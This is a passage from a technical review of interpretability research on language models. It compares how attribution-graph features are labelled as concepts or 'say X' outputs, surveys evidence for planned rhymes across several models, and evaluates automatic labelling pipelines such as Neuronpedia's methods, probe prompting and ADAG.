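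Ameisen and colleagues write that "even imperfect labels" for abstract features let them find significant structure in their graphs. This is plausible because the arrows don't depend on the labels. If an annotator calls the Texas law feature just "Texas", the path from Dallas through that feature to "say Austin" doesn't change. Similarly, a narrow "say during" feature can be in the right place in a graph even if its label is too broad.

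But the same researchers say that one of the major sources of error in their method is the gap between how people interpret features and what the features represent. They write that their labels are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature fires.

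## Planned words in verse: concept features or "say" features?

A slightly broad label may do no harm in some graphs, but in graphs of rhyming poems the main conclusion depends on whether a feature detects a concept or promotes saying it. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku before it began a line ending in that word, and they concluded that the model had planned the ending. That conclusion would be wrong if the features only carried over the sound of the previous line or only pushed the model to say "rabbit" next.

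### "Rabbit" before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, writing most of the line with no ending in mind and looking for a rhyme at the last word, as the researchers expected. Or it could have planned, choosing a possible ending first and then writing a line that leads to it.

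They traced the graph back from the output "rabbit" and found this path:

- At the end of the first line, "it" activates features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et".
- At the line break, which is also a token, the rhyme features activate "rabbit" and "habit" features.
- At the last position before the rhyme, the "rabbit" features activate "say rabbit" features, which promote the output.

The "say rabbit" features are ordinary output features, but the "rabbit" features on the line break are harder to classify. Example text suggests that such features detect a word. A similar "green" feature from another poem fires on the word "green" in many contexts, even when it is misspelled. But the "rabbit" features fire before "rabbit" appears in the couplet, so they have no such word to detect. They don't fit the usual "say rabbit" role either, because the next word is "His" and "rabbit" comes six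 words later.

"Rabbit" is therefore a reasonable name for the concept, but it doesn't tell a reader what the features do on this prompt. Neither do their activating contexts, if these mostly show the word itself. There are at least three possibilities, and they predict different results when researchers change the features at the line break:

| Possible role | Expected result of changing the features |
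|---|---|
| A lingering association with the rhyme of the first line | The ending stays the same |
| An early "say rabbit" feature | The next word changes |
| A plan to end the line with "rabbit" | The ending changes, and so do the words that lead up to it |

### Changing the planned word

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected the "green" feature at one position at a time, and the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. The "rabbit" features were active only there, so there was nothing to suppress elsewhere, but injecting "green" elsewhere didn't change the final word either. If "green" were a "say green" feature, injecting it should have had the strongest effect at the last position, right before the final word.

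They then made a graph for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features were active, and they promoted features that fire before comparisons such as "like a". When the "rabbit" features were suppressed, the model replaced "like" with wording that led to the other candidate, "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". A lingering rhyme association wouldn't explain this change, because "rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it".

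The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," for example, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." One of the lines they list as a success for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare". This is a single case, but it is more consistent with a feature that represents the animal than with one that promotes a particular token.

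The 70% figure measures how well an injected feature controls the ending, not how often Haiku plans on its own. The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. Their CLT may have missed features in the rest, or the model may not always plan.

### Two conditions instead of a label

Hanna and Ameisen, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning in a way that doesn't depend on a feature's label. A model plans for a word or concept if it has an internal representation of it that meets two conditions:

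- **Forward planning:** The representation causes the model to output the word or concept later than the next token.
- **Backward planning:** The representation also causes the model to write text that prepares for it.

The paper's example of the difference is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". An "Austin" representation may already be active on the word "Texas", and removing it might stop the model from saying "Austin" two tokens later. That would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because the model can predict "is" without knowing the capital.

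Both conditions require evidence of cause and effect, so predicting a future word from a model's activations isn't enough. Hanna and Ameisen trained a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, to predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story. The probe worked fairly well for some models. But when they replaced the activations at the probed position with those from a prompt that led to a different animal, the models switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

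Their main tests used short prompts with a grammatical choice. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to produce "an" before the noun. Other prompts required "is" or "are" before a number, or "el" or "la" before a Spanish noun. They traced five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen labeled some of the graphs by hand, then used a rule to find planning features automatically. A feature had to be active on the last word of the prompt. It also had to promote the planned word (or the beginning of it) or have the word in five of its ten strongest activating contexts. This rule accepts both an "accountant" feature and a "say acc" feature, so it leaves open which role a feature has. Evidence of planning had to come from interventions:

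- Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely on prompts the models had answered correctly.
- Multiplying their activations by five made "an" much more likely on prompts where the models had wrongly chosen "a". Doing the same to random features didn't help.
- When the researchers froze all other features, so that the planning features could act only directly on the output, the effects were much weaker.

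The third result suggests that an "accountant" feature mostly works by activating features that promote the article, an effect its token list wouldn't show.

The interventions had almost no effect on prompts that required "a", the more common article, which the models tended to choose anyway. The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest gave "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The interventions also had little effect on the Spanish prompts, where the researchers found few planning features. So even within one model family, planning for a noun depends on the model's size and the task.

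### Rhyming without much preparation

Hanna and Ameisen then gave the Qwen models 985 first lines of couplets. In the larger models, the graphs show a different mechanism from Haiku's. These models start the second line with little planning. Toward the end of that line, "near end of line" features activate and direct attention back to the end of the first line, where features for its rhyme sound are active. Those rhyme features activate similar features in the second line, which promote a rhyming word.

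To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and injected those from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while they normally rhyme correctly about 60% of the time. The rhyme features therefore affect a word several tokens later.

To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the model fill it in while they kept steering toward the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both lines, so the earlier words in the steered line did not make it more likely. In the larger models, steering had changed those words more than random sampling would, but a change alone did not count as backward planning.

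A change from "like" to another word doesn't in itself show that a model is preparing for a different ending. The evidence for Haiku is stronger because its graph connects "rabbit" to comparisons and the replacement word suits "habit", but Lindsey and colleagues judged this kind of fit from a small number of examples.

The Qwen graphs also show that a "say" feature can be part of a plan. In a few couplets, a "say night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen amplified this feature in simple children's stories, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". The feature can therefore lead the model to write the words that introduce "night", as well as promoting "night" itself. Such features were rare, and most steered outputs lacked at least one of the promoted word, coherent text and a suitable lead-up.

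Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found broader evidence of planning. They studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and steered them toward different rhymes by adding the average difference between activations for two rhyme sounds. To test for backward planning, they gave each model a finished second line without its last word or the first line, and let the model complete it. Even without the first line, all the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. The same was true of lines written under steering. For example, steering Gemma2 9B toward "-ight" changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "golden" makes "light" a natural ending.

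These results are good evidence that models write toward a rhyme, but not that they choose the word at the line break. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry most of the rhyme information, usually contributing toward the end of the line. A model could retrieve the sound "-ight" at that point and still write "golden" before "light". The vectors also represent families of rhyming words, so these experiments can't show whether a model plans a particular word.

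### When the line break only carries the rhyme

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested more directly whether rhyme information at the line break is just left over from the first line. In the largest models of three families (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3), probes predicted the rhyming word much better from activations at the line break than from activations at later positions. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme and checked whether the model's ending changed to match the new rhyme.

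Only Gemma-3-27B clearly depended on the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced the activations there at every layer, it produced the other rhyme 67% of the time. The rate was at most 7% in the other 13 models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Most of those models often switched rhymes when the activations on the last word of the first line were replaced, so they seem to take the rhyme from that word. In such a model, the label "rhymes with -ight" might perfectly describe the contexts where a line-break feature activates, even if the feature has no effect on the rhyme.

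Steering successfully at the last word of the first line is also weaker evidence of planning than doing so at the line break, because changing the activations at the word is close to changing the word itself. A model that improvised would respond to that too.

In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. This model meets the forward condition, although the result is based on five pairs of prompts. Ma and Rui didn't measure whether the change also affected how the model prepared for the rhyme, so their experiment doesn't test the backward condition.

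### What an early "say" feature does

An early "say" feature should change the next word without changing the rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports this result in small open models. Jacopin had no attribution graphs for the study's transcoders, and so selected features by the words their decoders promote. The paper acknowledges that this method favors "say X" features.

In one test on Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin suppressed features for the natural rhyme and injected an "around" feature at the line break before the model wrote the last line of a poem. The injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the line kept the poem's original rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out." Injecting "rabbit" at the line break in Haiku instead put the word at the end of the line, often after words that prepared for it. This contrast is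 some of the best evidence that Haiku's "rabbit" features aren't just "say rabbit" features that fire early.

The comparison isn't exact, because the models differ greatly in size and the researchers chose their features differently. To check whether the selection method had missed a plan, Jacopin also replaced the entire state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, so the replacement had no clear effect. That test covered only Gemma 2 2B, and Jacopin treats the results as a limit on where Haiku's mechanism occurs rather than a refutation of it.

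The word "planning" can itself be a misleading label. Earlier in the year, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported a "planning site" in two of these small models. The prompts stopped just before the rhyming word, and the intervention worked at the final position, where a "say" feature can act directly on the next token. A note added in July corrected the term to "commitment site" and stated that the line break had no causal effect in these models.

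Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the original carrot prompt to an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." To count as planning, a feature had to promote a future word. Suppressing the feature early also had to remove that word from the output and change both the next token and at least one word in between. No features met these criteria on the couplet. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the final position, which suggests improvisation. However, the first criterion would exclude a feature that represents a word without directly promoting it, so the method could miss a plan made of purely conceptual features.

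The same model did meet the criteria on some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs of values by the second item, which has index 1 in Python. A feature promoting "1" was already active when the model was about to write a comma, several tokens before the index. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma and never wrote the "1". Like "say night", the feature promotes a specific token and also affects the text that leads up to it.

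### The same couplet in a newer model

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied the carrot couplet again, using Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. At the line break, the description mentioned "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings, but it also suggested that the poem was about a rabbit. The representation might instead concern the poem's subject, which the word "carrot" alone could suggest.

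The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's state at the line break. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, at about the same rate. A change of subject could explain "mouse", but "house" appeared in the edited description only as a replacement for "habit", the other rhyming candidate. Its frequency suggests that the model's state at the line break also represents possible endings.

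The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at a different layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be inaccurate.

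## Automatic labels from example text, next tokens and test prompts

Researchers needed several experiments to learn what Haiku's "rabbit" features do, and nobody can do that for every node in a graph. Many labels on public graphs therefore come from a language model or a set of rules. These labels often have the same "say X" form as those in the hand-traced circuits, but they aren't always based on evidence of the feature's effect on X.

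### Why older methods missed "say" features

To label a feature automatically, a program usually collects text that strongly activates it and asks a language model what the activating parts have in common. Until June 2025, Neuronpedia's main method, which followed a design by Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, did not give the labeling model the tokens the feature promotes.

This works for a feature that fires on "Texas", because the highlighted words share a meaning. But a "say X" feature may fire on "of" in one text, "the" in another and a comma in a third. These tokens have little in common except the word that comes next, and nothing directs the labeling model to that word.

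Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, introduced a method called np_max-act-logits to fix this. According to Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* page, it attempts to replicate the automatic labeling in Anthropic's attribution-graph work. The labeling model receives:

- the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly
- the token that comes right after each of them
- the ten tokens the feature most promotes
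- the surrounding text, up to 24 tokens for each example

If the tokens that come next share a pattern, the labeling model must answer with "say" followed by the pattern. Lin ran the method on the last ten layers of transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, and Neuronpedia made the results the default labels shown when someone hovers over a feature in a graph.

### "Cities" and "say 8"

For one feature in layer 21, the old method's label mixed locations, political words and code. The new method labeled it "cities" because all its top promoted tokens were cities. For a feature in layer 20, the old method's label was only "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the labeling model. The new method labeled it "say 8" because the token after the highlight was always "8". Lin notes that this feature's top promoted tokens were unrelated to the number 8.

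These two labels are worded the wrong way round. "Cities" sounds like a feature that detects cities, but the evidence for it is a list of tokens the feature promotes. The evidence for "Say 8" is a pattern in the tokens that come next, although the label sounds like a feature that promotes "8".

The feature labeled "say 8" can't be reacting to the 8 itself, because a language model has no access to the next token. If the feature fires in citations just before an 8, something earlier in the text must make the 8 predictable, and the feature must be responding to it. But the feature might promote "8" only through features in the five remaining layers, or it might lower the logit of "8", like the feature that suppresses "Austin". The labeling model is given only promoted tokens, so it could easily label both kinds of feature "say 8".

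When OpenAI's o3 model labeled a GPT-2 feature "photo captions", the published label accidentally included some of the model's working, which numbers the promoted tokens 3. This suggests that the labeling model checks them third. If it stops at the first pattern it finds, it could settle on "say 8" before it checks the promoted tokens.

The label also depends on the labeling model. For the same early-layer feature in Gemma-2-2B, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the label "con" and GPT-4.1 nano gave "science/tech". "Con" is a piece of "non-consecutively", a word in the example, and "science/tech" describes the kind of text that word came from.

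### Later versions of the method

Neuronpedia has since added other methods. One, described in its *np_acts-logits-general*, gives the labeling model fewer instructions and relies more on the model's intelligence. It uses the same four kinds of evidence, but the rules the labeling model repeats in its leaked reasoning don't mention the "say" format. Some of the labels are more careful, such as "'one' followed by common words", which describes what comes next without implying that the feature promotes it.

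The labeling model can still confuse the two. One leaked answer on Neuronpedia is about a feature that fires on words in famous titles, such as "Importance" in *The Importance of Being Earnest*. According to the answer, the feature predicts "of" after "Importance". The promoted tokens do include "of", but also "Sincerely" and the Spanish word "quiero", and the answer mostly ignores that list. Another answer on Neuronpedia is about a feature that fires on "Sho" before "oting" and on "Pak" before "Tong". It also describes the feature as predicting the next token, although the promoted tokens include "ekeeping" and "spotless" but neither "oting" nor "Tong". Nearly every token in a text is followed by another, so this reasoning could make almost any feature look like a predictor.

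A simpler method, described in Neuronpedia's *np_max-act*, leaves out the promoted tokens. It gave a layer 5 feature from a CLT for Gemma-2-2B the label "say" on Neuronpedia. The feature may fire on the word "say", or the labeling model may have started a "say X" label and not finished it.

### Explicit rules for "X" and "say X"

Patel and colleagues use GPT-5 mini to label features, with explicit rules for separating the two roles. They give it five activating examples for each feature, along with the tokens the feature most promotes and most suppresses. If the highlighted tokens are content words, such as names or nouns, the label should be the concept itself. If they are structural words that lead up to the concept, the label should be "say X". A consistent next token also favors "say X", but when the evidence is unclear, the label should be the concept.

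The prompt treats activating text as the main evidence and promoted tokens as potentially noisy, so a "say X" label can still be based on the text that follows the highlight. The rules do make the label harder to assign, and the list of suppressed tokens could reveal a feature that activates before a word but lowers that word's logit.

GPT-5 mini then groups the features into supernodes, with instructions not to mix "X" with "say X" or "suppress X". This safeguard depends on the earlier descriptions. The prompt for describing a single feature offers only three types (input, output and abstract), so a feature that suppresses "Austin" might be labeled "say Austin" before grouping starts.

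Patel and colleagues compared their automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B that Hanna and colleagues had annotated. A language model read a group's description and had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a member of the group. It picked correctly 67% of the time for human groups, 81% to 83% for automatic groups of roughly similar size, and 22% for random groups. But this test only compares descriptions with each other, so if GPT-5 mini wrongly describes a feature as "say Austin", the feature will still appear to fit a "say Austin" group very well.

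Their intervention test is more convincing. On 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas one, the pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country. Amplifying these groups made the correct capital more likely, and suppressing them made it less likely. Groups that mainly promoted the name of the state would probably have done the opposite. But on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the known steps. Patel and colleagues note that their pipeline ignores each feature's layer, its position in the prompt and its arrows.

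### Labeling features with test prompts

Example text comes from a general collection, so it may not contain the comparison an annotator needs. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, instead write short test prompts for each graph and label the features with fixed rules. The method has five steps:

1. Compute an attribution graph for Gemma-2-2B, using a CLT with about 2.5 million features, and keep the features that account for 95% of the influence.
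2. Have a language model pick out the main concepts in the prompt and write four or five new prompts about them, called probes, with similar wording.
3. Record how strongly each feature fires on every token of every probe.
4. Use these activations to assign the feature a role and a name.
5. Merge features with the same role and name into a supernode.

The rules distinguish content words from function words, a fixed list of 87 words such as "is", "the" and "of". A program checks the roles in this order, and the first match wins:

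| Role | Typical behavior | Main cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Fires on one particular token | Same peak token in at least 80% of probes, and no other peak token |
| Say X | Fires on function words near X | Function-word score of at least 50, confidence of at least 0.90, layer 7 or later |
| Relationship | Fires weakly or strongly across much of the prompt | Median sparsity below 0.45 |
| Concept | Fires on several related content words | Most of the remaining features |

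The function-word score for "say X" compares a feature's strongest activation on a function word, $m_F$, with its strongest activation on a content word, $m_C$:

$$100 \times \frac{m_F - m_C}{\max(m_F, m_C)}$$

A feature that reaches 10 on a function word passes if it never exceeds 5 on a content word. The confidence is based on the share of probes activating the feature in which it peaks on a function word. If the confidence equals that share, one exception among five probes would lower it to 0.80, so the feature would have to peak on a function word every time.

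Birardi and Paulo describe "say X" features as belonging to the later half of the network, but their cutoff, layer 7, is only about a quarter of the way through Gemma-2-2B. The rule can therefore give a "say X" label to features in the first half of the model, where Arad and colleagues found output scores close to zero.

To name the feature, the program looks for the nearest content word within seven tokens of the peak. It searches forward from "is" or "the" and backward from "of". If a feature peaked on "of" in "The capital city of Texas", the program would name it "Say (city)", although "city" is already in the text and "Texas" comes next.

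### The "Say (capital)" feature

Birardi and Paulo illustrate the method with a feature from layer 20. On the Dallas prompt alone, it looks like a weak detector of the word "is". The probes show a clearer pattern:

| Prompt | Where the feature fires |
|---|---|
| The capital of the state containing Dallas is | "is" (3.6) |
| The capital city of Texas is Austin | "is" (26.3) |
| The primary city serving as the seat of government for a state is the capital city | "as" (17.0), "the" before "seat" (20.9), "is" (29.9), "the" before "capital" (62.9) |
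| A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas | Nowhere |
| A state in the United States is Texas | Nowhere |
| The state in which a city is located is the state containing | Nowhere |

The last three prompts all contain "is" but don't activate the feature, so it doesn't just detect that word. It also doesn't activate on the word "capital". It passes every test for "say X" because it is in a late layer and, in every prompt where it activates, does so only on function words. Its strongest peak comes right before "capital", so its label is "Say (capital)".

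Only the strongest peak comes immediately before "capital", although Birardi and Paulo write that all of them do. In the Texas probe the next word is "Austin", and one of the weaker peaks comes before "seat of government". The feature seems to fire when the text is about to name or describe a capital, so "say a capital" would be a better label than "Say (capital)", which suggests the word "capital" itself, a wrong answer on the Dallas prompt. The label also depends on the choice of probes. Without the one about the seat of government, the strongest peak would come before "Austin", and the rules would probably produce "Say (Austin)".

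Probes like these are good evidence of what activates a feature, because they vary the content and keep the wording similar. But the labeling rules use only activations and the feature's layer, not which logits the feature raises or lowers. A feature that fires on "is" before "Austin" and suppresses "Austin" therefore gets the same label as one that fires there and promotes "Austin". More probes wouldn't fix this, because they show only what activates a feature.

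The names also change with the prompt. The same 15 features were named "Say (Austin)" in the Dallas graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in a graph for Oakland. Since the tokens a feature promotes don't change with the prompt, these features can't directly promote only Austin in one graph and only Sacramento in the other. They may promote capitals in general, or work through later features that depend on the state. In both cases, the name describes the answer to the prompt more than it describes the feature.

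The rules also depend on English. When Birardi and Paulo tried an early version on the French antonym prompt "le contraire de 'petit' est", the "say X" rule either didn't apply or searched in the wrong direction. Adding French function words fixed the grouping.

### Swapping one answer for another

Birardi and Paulo tested their groups in 44,596 intervention runs. In a typical swap, they gave the model a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas and tried to make it output California's capital instead. They suppressed features from the original graph at −2× and amplified the corresponding features from the other graph, by default at 20×. They let attention change freely, which makes the test harder than it would be with frozen attention. A swap succeeded if the new answer appeared in the model's continuation.

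For each pair, they tried every combination of three concepts, here city, state and capital. They also searched for a better strength when the default failed, and kept the best result. As controls, they used random features from the same layers, excluding those in the relevant groups, and the most influential features in each graph, chosen without labels.

| Task | Pairs | Labeled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
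|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies, given a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% (56 pairs) |

Some of the success comes from the search, since only 31.4% of the state swaps worked with all three concepts and a fixed strength of 20×. But the search can't explain the whole gap, because the random features also got several attempts per pair. Their 0.7% success rate is puzzling, because the paper also gives 4.6% for single random sets without a search, and keeping the best of several attempts can't lower the rate. Both figures are far below 72.8%.

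The method did worse on products and much worse on paintings. The answers for paintings were first names such as "Claude" or "Pablo", which have many associations outside art. These graphs also had the largest share of error nodes of any task, about 17%. Birardi and Paulo developed the method on state capitals, so the good results for books are the best evidence that it works on other facts.

They could compare their automatic groups with human ones only for the Dallas graph. In 49 swaps to Austin, one from each other state, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and the human groups 38, a difference too small to favor either. The human groups amplified an average of 4 features per swap, compared with about 97 for the automatic groups. The automatic pipeline chose which features to suppress in both conditions, so this wasn't a test of human labels alone.

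### Why the swaps support the groups more than the roles

When Birardi and Paulo shuffled the labels among the human-selected features, none of the 49 swaps worked. This suggests that the swaps depend on which concept each feature belongs to. It doesn't show that the pipeline can distinguish detecting a concept from promoting it, because the swaps select features by concept. Groups named "Austin" and "Say (Austin)" both belong to the capital, so exchanging those two names would apparently leave the intervention unchanged.

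A swap that changes nearly a hundred features can also succeed when some of the labels are wrong. If a few features labeled "Say (Austin)" suppress "Austin", the others may still raise its logit enough for the swap to work. The disappearance of the old answer is even weaker evidence that the labels are right, because at the default settings random features removed it in 83% of the state swaps, compared with 93% for the labeled groups.

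Swapping a single concept is more informative. In the book task, amplifying only the features for the new book produced its author in 63.3% of cases, while amplifying only the features for the author did so in 10.0%. The first result is consistent with the book features representing the book and later parts of the model retrieving the author. The low rate for the author features is surprising if many of them promote the author's name, although a strength of 20× may have been too disruptive for them.

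Some failures revealed misleading labels. Birardi and Paulo tried to replace Windows with Oculus, the virtual reality brand, by changing only the "company" features. The model should have named the founder, Palmer Luckey, but "Rift", the name of an Oculus headset, rose to a probability of about 55% while "Palmer" stayed near zero. They concluded that the "company" groups in this task encode the identity of the product, so amplifying them promotes the product's name. Researchers could use a similar test to check the roles directly, by amplifying the "Austin" and "Say (Austin)" groups separately and measuring whether each one raises the logit of "Austin" at the next token.

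## Automatic labels from input and output attributions

Neuronpedia's labelers rely on example text and a fixed token list, and Birardi and Paulo's probe prompting relies on activations. Neither measures how much a node raised the logit of "Austin" on the prompt an annotator is studying. ADAG, a pipeline that Arora and colleagues released in April 2026, measures this for every node, along with which words of the prompt made the node fire. Language models then describe the input and output attributions separately.

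### Two lists for every node

Arora and colleagues mainly studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their nodes are individual MLP neurons, though the method would also work with transcoder features. Each node gets an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers. For a node with activation $m$, the entries are

$$\text{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad \text{Contrib}_j = m \cdot \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial m}$$

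Here $x_i$ is the embedding of the prompt's $i$-th token and $z_j$ is the logit of the $j$-th candidate next token. By default, the candidates are the model's five most likely next tokens. The first list, the input attribution, divides the credit for the node's activation among the prompt's tokens. The second list, the output contribution, gives the node's share of the credit for each candidate's logit.

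The derivatives cover both direct and indirect routes. For the invented "Texas" node from earlier, the contribution to "Austin" would be the full 2.6, whereas a token list would reflect only the direct 0.2.

To compute these derivatives, the researchers replace each nonlinear step with multiplication by a constant and hold the attention patterns fixed. As in other attribution graphs, the attributions therefore omit any effect a node has on where the model attends.

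### Why the nearest tokens are often not enough

Arora and colleagues use the term locality bias for the assumption, behind most labels, that the token where a feature fires and the tokens it promotes at that position are enough to describe it. This assumption can fail for a node on "Dallas", which may fire partly because of a word much earlier in the prompt and may affect an answer several tokens later.

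They tested the input side on 128 random neurons from each layer. For each neuron, they found the 20 passages that activated it most strongly in 1,000 web documents, each cut to 128 tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. In later layers, more of the attribution went to tokens further back.

The output-side analysis used 100 of the documents and identified the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the correct next token. In layer 0, more than half of these neurons were at a position before the one where the model made its prediction. The share was lower in later layers.

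These results give another reason people struggle to annotate the middle layers of a model. Annotators can read the rest of a snippet, but the highlight doesn't show which earlier words mattered.

In later layers, most of the input attribution goes to the special token at the start of every text, which Arora and colleagues leave out of the profiles. They suspect that this attribution only reflects a known pattern in which attention heads often attend to the first token when no other token has useful information. If so, leaving the token out loses little information, but the input description of a late neuron still covers less than half of the credit for its activation.

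### Keeping opposite effects apart

ADAG puts two nodes in the same group if they depend on similar parts of the prompt and have similar effects on the output. For each prompt, it computes the cosine similarity of the nodes' input attributions, $a$, and of their output contributions, $c$. It then combines them with a harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{2\,a^{+}c^{+}}{a^{+}+c^{+}}$$

The plus sign means that negative values become zero, and $S$ is zero if either similarity is zero. ADAG averages $S$ over all prompts where both nodes appear. Spectral clustering then splits the nodes into groups, with the number of groups chosen by hand.

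Suppose three nodes have identical input attributions, mostly from "Dallas". Their contributions to the logits of "Austin" and "Texas" are (3, 1) for node 1, (1, 3) for node 2 and (−1, −3) for node 3.

| Pair | Input similarity | Output similarity | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Nodes 1 and 3 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

With an ordinary mean, nodes 1 and 3 are still slightly similar because their triggers match. The harmonic mean removes that similarity, so a node that promotes "Austin" is unlikely to be grouped with one that suppresses it.

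The same example shows a weakness in the measure, because probabilities depend on the differences between logits. Node 1 increases the lead of "Austin" over "Texas" by 2, and node 2 reduces it by 2, yet their similarity is high. Node 3 lowers the logits of both words but lowers "Texas" more, so it favors "Austin". The measure groups node 1 with node 2, although node 3 is the one that shifts the choice between these two words in the same direction as node 1.

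On questions about state capitals, Arora and colleagues counted how often two nodes in the same group had opposite signs for every candidate token:

| Method | Opposing pairs, 16 groups | Opposing pairs, 64 groups |
|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ADAG with an ordinary mean, negative results set to zero | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| ADAG without normalization in the clustering step | 1.3% | 11.7% |
| k-means, a standard clustering algorithm | 14.4% | 10.3% |

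An ordinary mean also closes most of the gap between 0.1% and 14.4%, so the harmonic mean doesn't explain all of it. The clustering step matters at least as much as the harmonic mean. Without normalization, which corrects for some nodes having stronger links overall, the harmonic mean does no better than k-means at 64 groups.

The groups are also less distinct than these percentages suggest. ADAG's silhouette score was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. This score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer nodes are to their own group than to the nearest other group. And the test misses pairs that disagree on "Austin" but agree on one other candidate.

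### Scoring the two descriptions

A small language model trained for this task describes a group's inputs from prompts with the most important tokens highlighted. Claude Haiku 4.5 describes the outputs from each prompt, the candidate next tokens, and the group's effect on each candidate, scored from −10 to 10. These scores show which tokens the group suppresses. The candidates also include tokens that never appeared in the text, which should make the labeling model less likely to mistake the token that comes next in the text for the one the group promotes.

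A second model, called a simulator, predicts the numbers from the description alone. The score is the correlation between its predictions and the true values, where 1 is perfect. Arora and colleagues ran this test on eight groups they had built by hand in earlier work on the Dallas question. They also had an expert describe the same groups.

| Group | Input: LLM | Input: human | Output: LLM | Output: human |
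|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.941 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.610 |
| Texas | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
| capital | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.828 | 0.792 |
| state | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.810 | 0.477 |
| location | 0.771 | 0.618 | 0.739 | 0.579 |
| say Austin | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| say a capital | 0.797 | 0.853 | 0.727 | 0.518 |
| say a location | 0.465 | 0.545 | 0.846 | 0.656 |
| **Mean** | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.648 |

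The average scores for input descriptions are almost equal, but the language model did better than the human on the five groups without "say" in their names (0.90 against 0.83) and worse on the three "say" groups (0.57 against 0.69). The worst result was the input description for "say Austin", at 0.437. So even with direct evidence about the trigger, a language model had difficulty describing what makes a "say" group fire.

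The language model's large advantage on outputs should be discounted. Its scores are the best of 20 attempts, picked by the same simulator that does the scoring, and in a separate test of input descriptions, going from 5 attempts to 20 raised the scores substantially. The human descriptions also come from a single annotator. Although "say Austin" sounds like a complete description, the two output descriptions for that group tied at 0.598, which accounts for only about 36% of the variation in the group's effects.

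### Switching off the automatic groups

The researchers then ran the whole pipeline on the capitals questions with 64 groups and set one group at a time to zero. On the Dallas question, most groups made little difference on their own. These had clearer effects or were informative in other ways:

| Group switched off | Probability of "Austin" | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | |
| "capital city first token" | Not in the top five | Texas, 93.4% |
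| "capital city initiation" | 87.9% | Texas, 9.3% |
| "Dallas Texas" | 52.7% | Oklahoma, 22.1%; Atlanta, 11.8% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | 98.4% | Texas, 1.2% |

"not[...]" marks a group that suppresses something. The first result resembles what Lindsey and colleagues saw in Haiku, where some inhibition tests made the model name the state instead of its capital. The "Dallas Texas" result also makes sense. "Oklahoma" could be the start of "Oklahoma City", so the model seems to have still been producing a capital after losing the information about which state's capital to name.

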